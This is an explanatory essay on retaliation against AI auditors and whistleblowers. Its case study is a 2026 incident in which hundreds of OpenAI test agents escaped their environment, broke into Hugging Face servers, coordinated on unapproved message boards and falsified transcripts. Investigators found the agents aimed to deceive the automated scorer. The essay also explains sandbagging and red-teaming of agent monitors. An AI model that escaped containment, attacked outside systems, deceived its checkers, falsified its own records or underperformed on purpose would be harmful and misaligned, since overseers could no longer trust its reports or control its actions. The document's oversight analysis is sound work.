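# Protecting AI auditors and whistleblowers from retaliation, and keeping audits in many hands

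## Who checks AI developers, and how they can be silenced

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, know far more about those models than anyone else. They run most of the safety tests, hold the results and decide which to publish. Governments, customers and the public therefore rely on overseers, meaning anyone inside or outside the company who checks its conduct or systems. Some overseers are auditors, who examine evidence against a stated question or standard and report their findings. Others are whistleblowers, insiders who disclose wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

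A developer that judges the safety of its own model also wants to sell that model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on companies' internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Overseers are supposed to correct for this, but the same commercial motive gives a developer a reason to pressure them too. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of a US government study of AI accountability, quotes a warning from the researcher Deborah Raji and colleagues that fear of lawsuits or corporate retaliation can weaken an audit. The size of this effect depends on who the overseer is and what they have to lose.

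### Four groups of overseers

How much overseers can find depends on the access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, as any customer does. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the freedom to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material surrounding the model, including source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results. An auditor with only black-box access cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, and so cannot tell how dangerous the model would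 be without the filter.

Employees can see the most. A member of a safety team may work with the model's internals every day, attend internal meetings, and know which tests the company decided not to run. That employee can suddenly lose a salary, often shares in the company, and a reputation in an industry with few top employers.

Hired evaluators are outside organisations that a developer invites to test a model or review its methods, usually before release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a survey of nine developers, the evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included Apollo Research for deception, SecureBio for biology and Irregular for cybersecurity. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave any of them was between two and three weeks, and the deepest access let them query a version of the model without safety training or filters. This was better than usual,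 as Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of outside testing before release for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that it had commissioned none.

A developer can decline to invite an evaluator back, even one that takes no fee. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has no financial ties to OpenAI according to the index, apart from the free model use that OpenAI gives all its assessors. But METR still needs a developer's consent to examine anything unreleased, or to carry out investigations like its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined a hack that OpenAI's own AI agents carried out.

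Outside researchers, who include academics, independent security testers and journalists, have no arrangement with the developer. They mostly have black-box access through ordinary accounts, though anyone can examine the inside of a model whose weights the developer has released for download. The developer can close their accounts or sue them, and many have no employer's legal department to turn to. But they have signed fewer agreements that limit what they can say, so they are often freer to publish than overseers with more access, who have usually signed such agreements.

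Public inspectors work for governments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. Some inspectors get unusually deep access. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI showed the UK's AI Security Institute prototype safeguards and the unpublished design of its monitoring system. Public inspectors have government backing, but their budgets and jobs depend on political support, and at the end of 2025 they still relied largely on developers' consent to test models. Some also prefer to keep their full results internal. In an opinion piece on US government evaluations, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders did not know who the evaluators were or whether their assumptions were sound.

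### Means of pressure, from the most visible to the least

Violence and threats of violence are the hardest forms of retaliation to hide, since they tend to lead to a police report and sometimes a newspaper story. Public auditors in South Africa have been attacked and threatened.

When an AI developer fires someone for raising concerns, at least their colleagues can see the dismissal, but they can seldom see the reason for it. The employer can nearly always cite another cause, and outsiders can't check the personnel file. Retaliation against a hired evaluator is even harder to see, because contracts end all the time and a developer doesn't have to explain why it chose a different evaluator for its next model.

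A lawyer's letter threatening a lawsuit may silence a critic as well as a lawsuit would, but it costs little to send and, unlike a filed lawsuit, is not a public record. Former staff can also be silenced by agreements they signed when they joined or left. The Future of Life Institute, for example, faults Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company.

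When a developer withdraws an evaluator's access, it looks like routine business. The developer closes an account for breaking the terms of use, or provides a promised early version of a model late and with tight limits on the number of queries. Sometimes the innocent explanation is right, which makes this form of pressure hard to prove. The effect on oversight is the same whatever the motive. Apollo Research (2026), itself a hired evaluator, warned that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about keeping control of their models.

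Confidentiality terms and control over publication are the least visible ways to silence evaluators, because they take effect before there is any finding to dispute. Such terms are rarely public, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and must get written approval before they publish. The confidential material includes the evaluator's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any model version that is not public by the proposed publication date. A finding about an early version that is never released could therefore stay confidential well after the final version launches. In a separate excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

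OpenAI has reasons to review evaluators' reports before publication, since evaluators handle sensitive information and a review catches factual errors. The company writes that payment never depends on the result, and it points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after review. So the excerpts show that OpenAI can block publication, but not that it habitually does. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding, so outsiders have little means of checking. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also keep the final say over what goes into their system cards or model cards, the documents that accompany a new model and summarise its tests.

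Companies choose how much secrecy to require in their bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding faults. In OpenAI's 2026 biology bounty, a non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. In Google's bounty program, researchers decide when to disclose, though Google expects advance notice and may withhold the reward if disclosure endangers users.

### Retaliation, intimidation and the chilling effect

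Retaliation is harm done to an overseer because of what the overseer reported or might report. For example, a developer retaliates if it drops an evaluator from the next round of testing for publishing an unwelcome result. Intimidation is a threat of harm meant to change or prevent a report before it comes out. For example, a researcher might cancel a conference talk after receiving a threatening letter from a lawyer a week before, in which case the sender never has to carry out the threat.

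A chilling effect occurs when people who have not been punished themselves stay silent because they saw others punished or cannot tell what is allowed. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026. They then wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that everyone at the company was "left guessing where the line is". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Even if the denial is true, colleagues who suspect that the three were dismissed for speaking out will be just as careful as if they knew it.

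Chilling effects are hard to document because a researcher who drops a project out of fear has no reason to announce it. A short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the problem is small. At a workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy helped convene, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on law for security researchers, said real examples of chilled research would help the case for legal protection.

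### When an overseer speaks

An overseer who has found something bad has to decide whether to report it. Most of that decision fits in one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the report changes something, *V* the value the overseer puts on that change, *q* the chance of punishment and *C* the cost of the punishment. The overseer speaks if

*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*

*V* and *C* must be in the same unit, so *V* is best read as the sum the overseer would personally give up to bring about the change.

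An employee who discovers that a safety test was faulty may stay silent despite caring a great deal about the outcome and thinking that punishment is unlikely. For example, the employee might think a report has a 10 percent chance of delaying the release, and be willing to give up $500,000 for that delay. The expected benefit of reporting is then $50,000. If dismissal would cost $300,000 in pay, shares and legal fees, and the employee puts its chance at 30 percent, the expected cost is $90,000, which exceeds the benefit.

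Protection can change that answer in three ways. First, it can lower the chance of punishment, through a law against dismissing whistleblowers or a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that good-faith research within set rules will not bring lawsuits or account bans. If *q* falls to 15 percent, the right side drops to $45,000 and the employee speaks. Second, it can lower the cost of punishment. If a legal defence fund or a right to back pay instead halves *C* to $150,000, the right side is also $45,000. Third, it can raise the effect of a report, for instance by giving the employee a route to a regulator with the power to stop the release. At a *p* of 20 percent the left side is $100,000, and the employee speaks even though the danger is as great as before. Smaller changes can also be enough in combination. Neither cutting *q* to 24 percent nor raising *p* to 15 percent would be enough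 by itself, but together they give $75,000 on the left and $72,000 on the right, so the employee speaks.

Pressure moves the same quantities in the opposite direction. Violence mainly raises *C*. If the employee counts a physical attack as a loss of $5 million, any chance of one above 1 percent is enough to keep them silent. Control over publication lowers *p*, since a report that stays in the developer's files changes little. A chilling effect is a rise in bystanders' estimates of *q*. A colleague with the same stakes who put the chance of dismissal at 10 percent would speak, since the $50,000 in favor outweighs the $30,000 against. If another employee then loses their job and the colleague's estimate rises to 30 percent, the colleague stays silent, although nobody has threatened them.

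This model is crude. Some people report out of duty whatever the odds, and nobody knows their own *p* or *q* precisely. But because overseers have to guess, the danger they perceive is what deters them, and vague rules can silence people whom the developer never meant to punish.

### Imposed readings

A party that silences an overseer may control what everyone believes about the evidence without changing the evidence itself. An imposed reading is an interpretation that prevails because one party has removed, silenced or forced into agreement everyone who might read the evidence differently.

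Suppose a model under test plans most of a cyberattack and then botches the last step. The test log is consistent with two explanations. The model may lack the skill to finish, or it may have noticed the test and underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator suspects sandbagging and asks for permission to publish that view. The developer refuses and states in its system card that the model cannot carry out the attack. That may be true, but readers can't check it, and they don't know that the evaluator suspected otherwise.

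Someone without a contract would struggle to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI says assessors may be able to detect it only by reading the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and evaluators get that access under confidentiality. OpenAI lets evaluators publish independent tests of a released model without approval, but a test that shows only the model's outputs may not reveal whether the model underperformed on purpose or lacked the ability.

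Agreement among overseers can look the same in print whether it is honest or the developer has suppressed dissent, so its value as evidence depends on whether disagreement would have been published. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to lack a skill or to be sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding the skill. Suppose also that evaluators who are free to disagree endorse "lacks the skill" 90 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when the model is sandbagging. Their endorsement then moves the reader to odds of 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent, that the model lacks the skill. If the developer can keep every disagreement out of print and secure an endorsement either way, the same endorsement appears whichever explanation is true, and the reader's odds should stay even, however many names are on the document.

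## The 2026 outside investigation of OpenAI and the firing of three safety researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Hundreds of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

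OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist published their findings on 26 August. About five weeks later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired.

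### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

On 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer after an incident of this kind. Outsiders can therefore see what the negotiation left out. Six of the seven agreed questions closely match ones on METR's list: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. That question is reasonable, but it is also the one most likely to shift some of the blame from OpenAI's training to a test that other people had designed.

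The investigators did not look into three topics on METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The two sides also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

OpenAI set the investigation's period as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the data the investigators reviewed was from 7 July or later, which is why press reports describe the scope as a single week. OpenAI staff said at a security conference in early August that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both facts fell outside the investigation.

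The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. During the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them overlapping with the first set, from a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. METR reports that each return visit led to substantial revisions. If the investigation had ended as planned, the investigators would have had to generalise from a small sample that OpenAI had chosen.

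Some limits on the investigators' access remained until the end. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset, though OpenAI supplied more data on several occasions. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they described as forthcoming.

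They also had too much material to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and the message board added 1.2 million entries. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 worth of free access over the six days. They took no other payment. But instances of the same model made up the remaining 5 percent or so of the agents under investigation. METR reports that Sol made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They checked samples by hand where they could, but often had to rely on its judgment. Using another developer's model would have removed the conflict of interest, but that model would probably have made mistakes too.

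### OpenAI's right to redact

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In exchange, it agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The text marks one removal about the unreleased model, concerning how OpenAI had trained and used it.

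A statement like this makes censorship harder to hide. If OpenAI had insisted on cutting an important finding and had refused any wording that admitted the cut, the investigators could not honestly have published the same statement. Readers would have known that something was missing, though not what it was. But OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Those changes may have been improvements, but readers cannot judge them from a redaction statement.

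Even so, these terms were better than the ones OpenAI had published in November 2025 for ordinary testing before a model's release. The terms of those contracts are themselves confidential. Under one excerpt, an evaluator may make disclosures that a law or a court requires, but must try to limit them, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. An evaluator under such a contract would have had trouble telling the public even as much as METR did about the limits of its work.

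### Four accounts of one incident

OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as the 91-page report from METR and Redwood. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking it was not part of their job. Hugging Face had already released an analysis on 29 July. A fourth account came from researchers who had no arrangement with any of the companies and found further traces of the agents on the open internet.

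OpenAI could cover the longest period and was the only party that could explain its own failures. According to Forlini, OpenAI admitted that it did not learn of the attack for a week, that its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also reported that unintended communication among agents had risen sharply during training. METR and Redwood could not have established any of this under their terms. But OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents or any of the messages between agents that its staff had shown at the conference three weeks earlier.

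The investigators filled in much of that. They described the instructions in general terms, quoted the agents' messages and reasoning, and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. METR and Redwood also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Many media accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers, which a reader could easily have concluded from the record of the break-in alone, but the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. The investigators' explanation is more worrying for anyone who checks AI systems, because it means the agents put most of their effort into deceiving whatever was checking them.

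Hugging Face's evidence came from computers that OpenAI did not control. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's analysis included lines of code and evidence from its own systems, while OpenAI's was nearly all text. Hugging Face could show what had happened to its servers, but it had no access to the agents' reasoning and couldn't have known why they acted as they did.

The outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. The researchers also suggested that OpenAI had known of this by June and had taken steps to cut off access. Someone who read only the METR and Redwood report, which detailed one week in July, could have mistaken that week for the whole episode.

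By early September, nobody could have imposed a single account, because anyone could compare OpenAI's report with three others. This isn't evidence that OpenAI tried to impose one. The company invited the investigators in while its own inquiry was still going on, gave them more data than it had first planned, and published admissions that embarrassed it. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent.

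The accounts were less independent than their number suggests, though. METR and Redwood got their transcripts and the message board's contents from OpenAI, so where the two reports agree about those records, the agreement adds little evidence. To test the data, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the activity. This test would expose a careless omission, but not one made consistently in both datasets. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of removals. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, in what looked like small experiments.

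The variety of accounts was also partly luck. Hugging Face and the outside researchers needed nobody's permission because the agents had left traces on other people's computers. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, every public account would have come from OpenAI or from people working there on OpenAI's terms.

### A senator's questions and Altman's promise

On 9 September, two weeks after the reports appeared, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and limited it to a week of data. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested, whether they had seen the full logs for the whole operation, and whether their data had included the German website. Blumenthal also asked when the Safety and Security Committee, which advises OpenAI's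 board, learned of the breaches and what part it played in overseeing the investigation. The senator gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer, and argued that the episode showed the need for mandatory independent audits.

According to the METR and Redwood report, the investigators did not have records for the whole operation because the agreed period excluded most of it. They could ask for more data within that period and often got it. The report contains no evidence that OpenAI secretly cut the data after agreeing to provide it. The restriction was in the terms, and the investigators disclosed it, which allowed a senator to ask about it.

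On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its systems, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Such access would have removed several of the limits on the August investigation. Evaluators with ongoing access don't have to negotiate a period of access after something goes wrong, and if they can look through internal systems, they will sometimes find records that nobody thought to offer.

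Ten days later, OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly give companies such time because an early report can help attackers. Who decides when that time ends is the important detail for auditors.

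METR was free to discuss its findings in public. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate on 30 September.

### The dismissals

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the individuals had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies".

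OpenAI later said that the three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not publicly said which policy each person broke, or how.

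The researchers' accounts differ from one another, and they don't all concern outside evaluators.

Korbak was responsible for communicating with METR. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the reason given was how he had communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as the work went on, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

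Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, meaning people's ability to detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. The work required a lot of contact with outsiders. According to the letter, the work was coordinated with board members and top executives, and Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni says that in the exit call OpenAI complained that he had talked too much with outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies the leak and called the stated reasons a pretext.

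Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. By her account, the executive's messages appeared alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

All three deny leaking information to *The Information*, a technology news site that published an article on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. They write that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree limits on models that are hard to monitor. They also mention rumours about a memo for the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

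Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers within a short period, citing their handling of sensitive information, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. By their own accounts, Balesni shared edited material outside the company and Wang opened an email meant for someone else. OpenAI also endorsed the letter's recommendations to embed outside auditors, keep models monitorable and protect open discussion with other safety researchers.

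The dispute is over whether the rules were clear at the time, whether the three researchers broke them, and whether that was the real reason they were fired. OpenAI told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says his contact with METR was the only reason he heard. Both accounts could be true if a manager mentioned only one item from a longer file, or one of them could be wrong. OpenAI could also have had good grounds for one dismissal and poor grounds for another.

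Outsiders do not know what information OpenAI believes the three mishandled, who received it, or what the written policies said in July and August. METR knows what Korbak told its staff, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It might have declined out of respect for a personnel matter, because of its confidentiality duties, or because it needs OpenAI's permission for most of its work there, so its silence does not show what it thinks.

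### What became of the promised access

OpenAI kept working with METR, although Korbak and colleagues had feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. The exercise may have taken place before the dismissals, so the publication date is only weak evidence that the work continued. Stronger evidence came on 16 November, when OpenAI named METR in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as one of four organisations whose staff would work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

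METR's new assignment is wider in one respect than its August work, whose terms excluded all questions about training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and will set its own priorities within that run.

But the access is not what Altman had promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says the pilot's terms are not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff members who take part and decides on any request for further access. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

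The terms have become more generous in some ways and less in others:

| | Ordinary testing, OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | METR and Redwood, August 2026 | Transluce, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inside OpenAI | Not specified | Six days | Six weeks |
| OpenAI's control over the text | Written approval before publication | May redact non-public information | May request redaction of non-public information |
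| What assessors may reveal about limits | Terms are confidential | General terms, and whether important redactions went unexplained | Requests that OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected conclusions |
| Findings on unreleased models | Only with OpenAI's permission | Published, subject to redaction | Not for publication |
| Payment | Offered | None, apart from free model use | None, apart from free computing |

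The row on unreleased models matters most, because the public will see only Transluce's results about models that OpenAI has released. About 95 percent of the agents that METR and Redwood studied ran on an unreleased model. If Transluce's terms had applied in August, nearly all of the investigators' main findings would have stayed private. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will read them.

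Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can tell readers so.

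NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI also keeps a list of approved employees for the assessors to talk to. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

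OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't settled. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for starting the programme voluntarily, but that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Both judgments seem right, since the November terms clearly improve on ordinary pre-release testing but give evaluators much less than they would have expected if they believed Altman in September.

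### Why unclear rules silence people even after a justified dismissal

Even if each of the three researchers seriously broke a written rule, their colleagues can't see the evidence. They do know that two of the three say the reason given for their firing was contact with outside organisations, so anyone whose job involves similar contact has to guess whether they could be fired for it too.

Even a small doubt about whether a company will retaliate can stop a researcher from calling an evaluator to point out that a dataset is incomplete. One call seldom changes much, so suppose the researcher would give up $1,000 to have the evaluator know. If dismissal would cost the researcher $300,000, the call is worth making only if the chance of dismissal is below 1 in 300. Now suppose the researcher is 90 percent sure that the company is telling the truth and that ordinary calls are safe, but thinks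 that otherwise the call carries a 5 percent chance of dismissal. The overall chance is then 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200, which is too high for the researcher to make the call.

The same person might still report a grave danger. If they valued the effect of that report at $50,000, they would accept a risk of up to 1 in 6. Unclear rules therefore tend to stop routine help well before they stop dramatic disclosures. Outside investigators depend heavily on routine help, and its absence is hard to notice because evaluators don't know about the calls people decided not to make.

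The evidence that OpenAI's staff went quiet is thin. It comes mainly from the three researchers, who had left by then and had an interest in the claim. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess. This request makes sense whichever side is right about the dismissals. The memo's assurance that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns is less useful to a worried colleague, because OpenAI never gave that as its reason and the colleague needs to know which conversations and documents are allowed.

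### Why an investigation can depend on a few people inside

METR and Redwood could only request data that they knew existed. They learned about much of it from OpenAI's researchers, who explained how they had put the datasets together. An investigator without that help might have accepted the first 285 transcripts as a fair sample.

Suppose that an important dataset is missing, and that each of nine contacts has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is about 96 percent. If six of the nine are removed, the chance falls to 66 percent. If all nine remain but are so nervous that each has only a 10 percent chance of mentioning it, the chance falls to 61 percent. In this example, scaring everyone does more damage than losing two-thirds of the contacts. Having many contacts is poor protection when they all have the same employer and the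 same reason to worry.

A company that dismisses an investigation's main contact, even for a sound reason, breaks up a working relationship. The replacement will need time to learn what the evaluators need and to earn their trust. OpenAI dismissed Korbak after the August report, so the dismissal cannot have affected that report. METR has since received a new assignment, which suggests that its relationship with OpenAI did not depend on Korbak alone.

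OpenAI's list of approved employees builds this dependence into the investigation. If the company chooses the contacts, it can leave out the people with the most to tell, even by accident. Direct access to records would reduce the problem, since an evaluator who can search internal messages does not need someone to mention them. This is one reason Von Arx's complaint about Slack matters.

### The company's need to enforce its rules

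OpenAI has a serious reply. Its safety staff handle unreleased models, trade secrets and details of security weaknesses, and no company could let each of them decide alone what to share. Evaluators can also have security problems. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer that could not discipline staff for careless sharing would probably protect itself by sharing less with evaluators. Safety work also can't excuse every disclosure, because any employee who leaked a document could then claim to have been doing safety work.

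Confidentiality can also explain why OpenAI has published so little about the dismissals. A detailed account could expose the information the company wanted to protect, or harm the three researchers, who could not easily respond. Employers often say little about why they fired someone, partly for these reasons.

This justifies having rules and enforcing them. It is a weaker argument for leaving staff unsure what the rules are, since a company can publish its policy on contact with evaluators without mentioning any individual. Nor does it require the public to take management's word, and the redaction statement in the August report suggests an alternative. Someone outside OpenAI's management, perhaps the Safety and Security Committee, could read the files and state publicly whether any of the dismissals was based on contact that the written policy allowed at the time. OpenAI would not have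 to reveal the information at issue. Whether whistleblower law protects such contact is a separate question.

The November terms have made the rules clearer, though perhaps not in the way the three researchers hoped. An employee on the approved list can now talk to an assessor with little fear of breaking an unstated rule. An employee who isn't on the list knows that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. Someone who wants to tell an assessor that a manager is hiding a problem can no longer do so under these terms without the company knowing.

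## Whistleblower law for AI company staff

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused even though he could have lost nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released most former staff from the promise.

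Terms like these deter people more than the risk of dismissal does, because the loss is nearly certain. An employee who would lose $2 million by warning the public, and who thinks the warning has a 10 percent chance of changing anything, would have to value that change at more than $20 million for speaking out to be worthwhile. Employees also had to decide whether to accept the terms as they left, when few could know what they might later want to say.

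In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were of little use to them because those protections cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

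No court or regulator ordered OpenAI to drop its exit terms, and a company that changes its contracts under public pressure can change them again once the pressure ends. Later in 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about allegedly illegal non-disclosure agreements, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. He introduced the bill in May 2025.

### Danger that breaks no law

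The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead protected workers one industry at a time. CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy in 1978, federal staff in 1989 and, later, airlines. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects people who report fraud against shareholders. None of these laws protects a researcher who reports a dangerous AI model, unless the danger also involves something the laws cover, such as misleading investors.

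State laws fill some of the gap, but most protect only reports that someone has broken a law. In 2024, no American statute prohibited a developer from releasing a model without testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons. An employee who told the authorities about such a release would have been reporting reckless but legal conduct, which most state laws don't cover. New York is the best-known exception, since its law also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

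Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. A government scientist can report a "substantial and specific danger" without naming a broken law, while a scientist at an AI company usually can't. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts applying this standard have never required federal staff to wait for a catastrophe before speaking, which partly answers the worry that the phrase is too vague to use.

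The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the gap in whistleblower protection. Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that the company's agents could escape their test environment, and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee. The break-in itself might have involved a crime, but the employee would have given the warning before any crime had occurred.

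### California's SB 53

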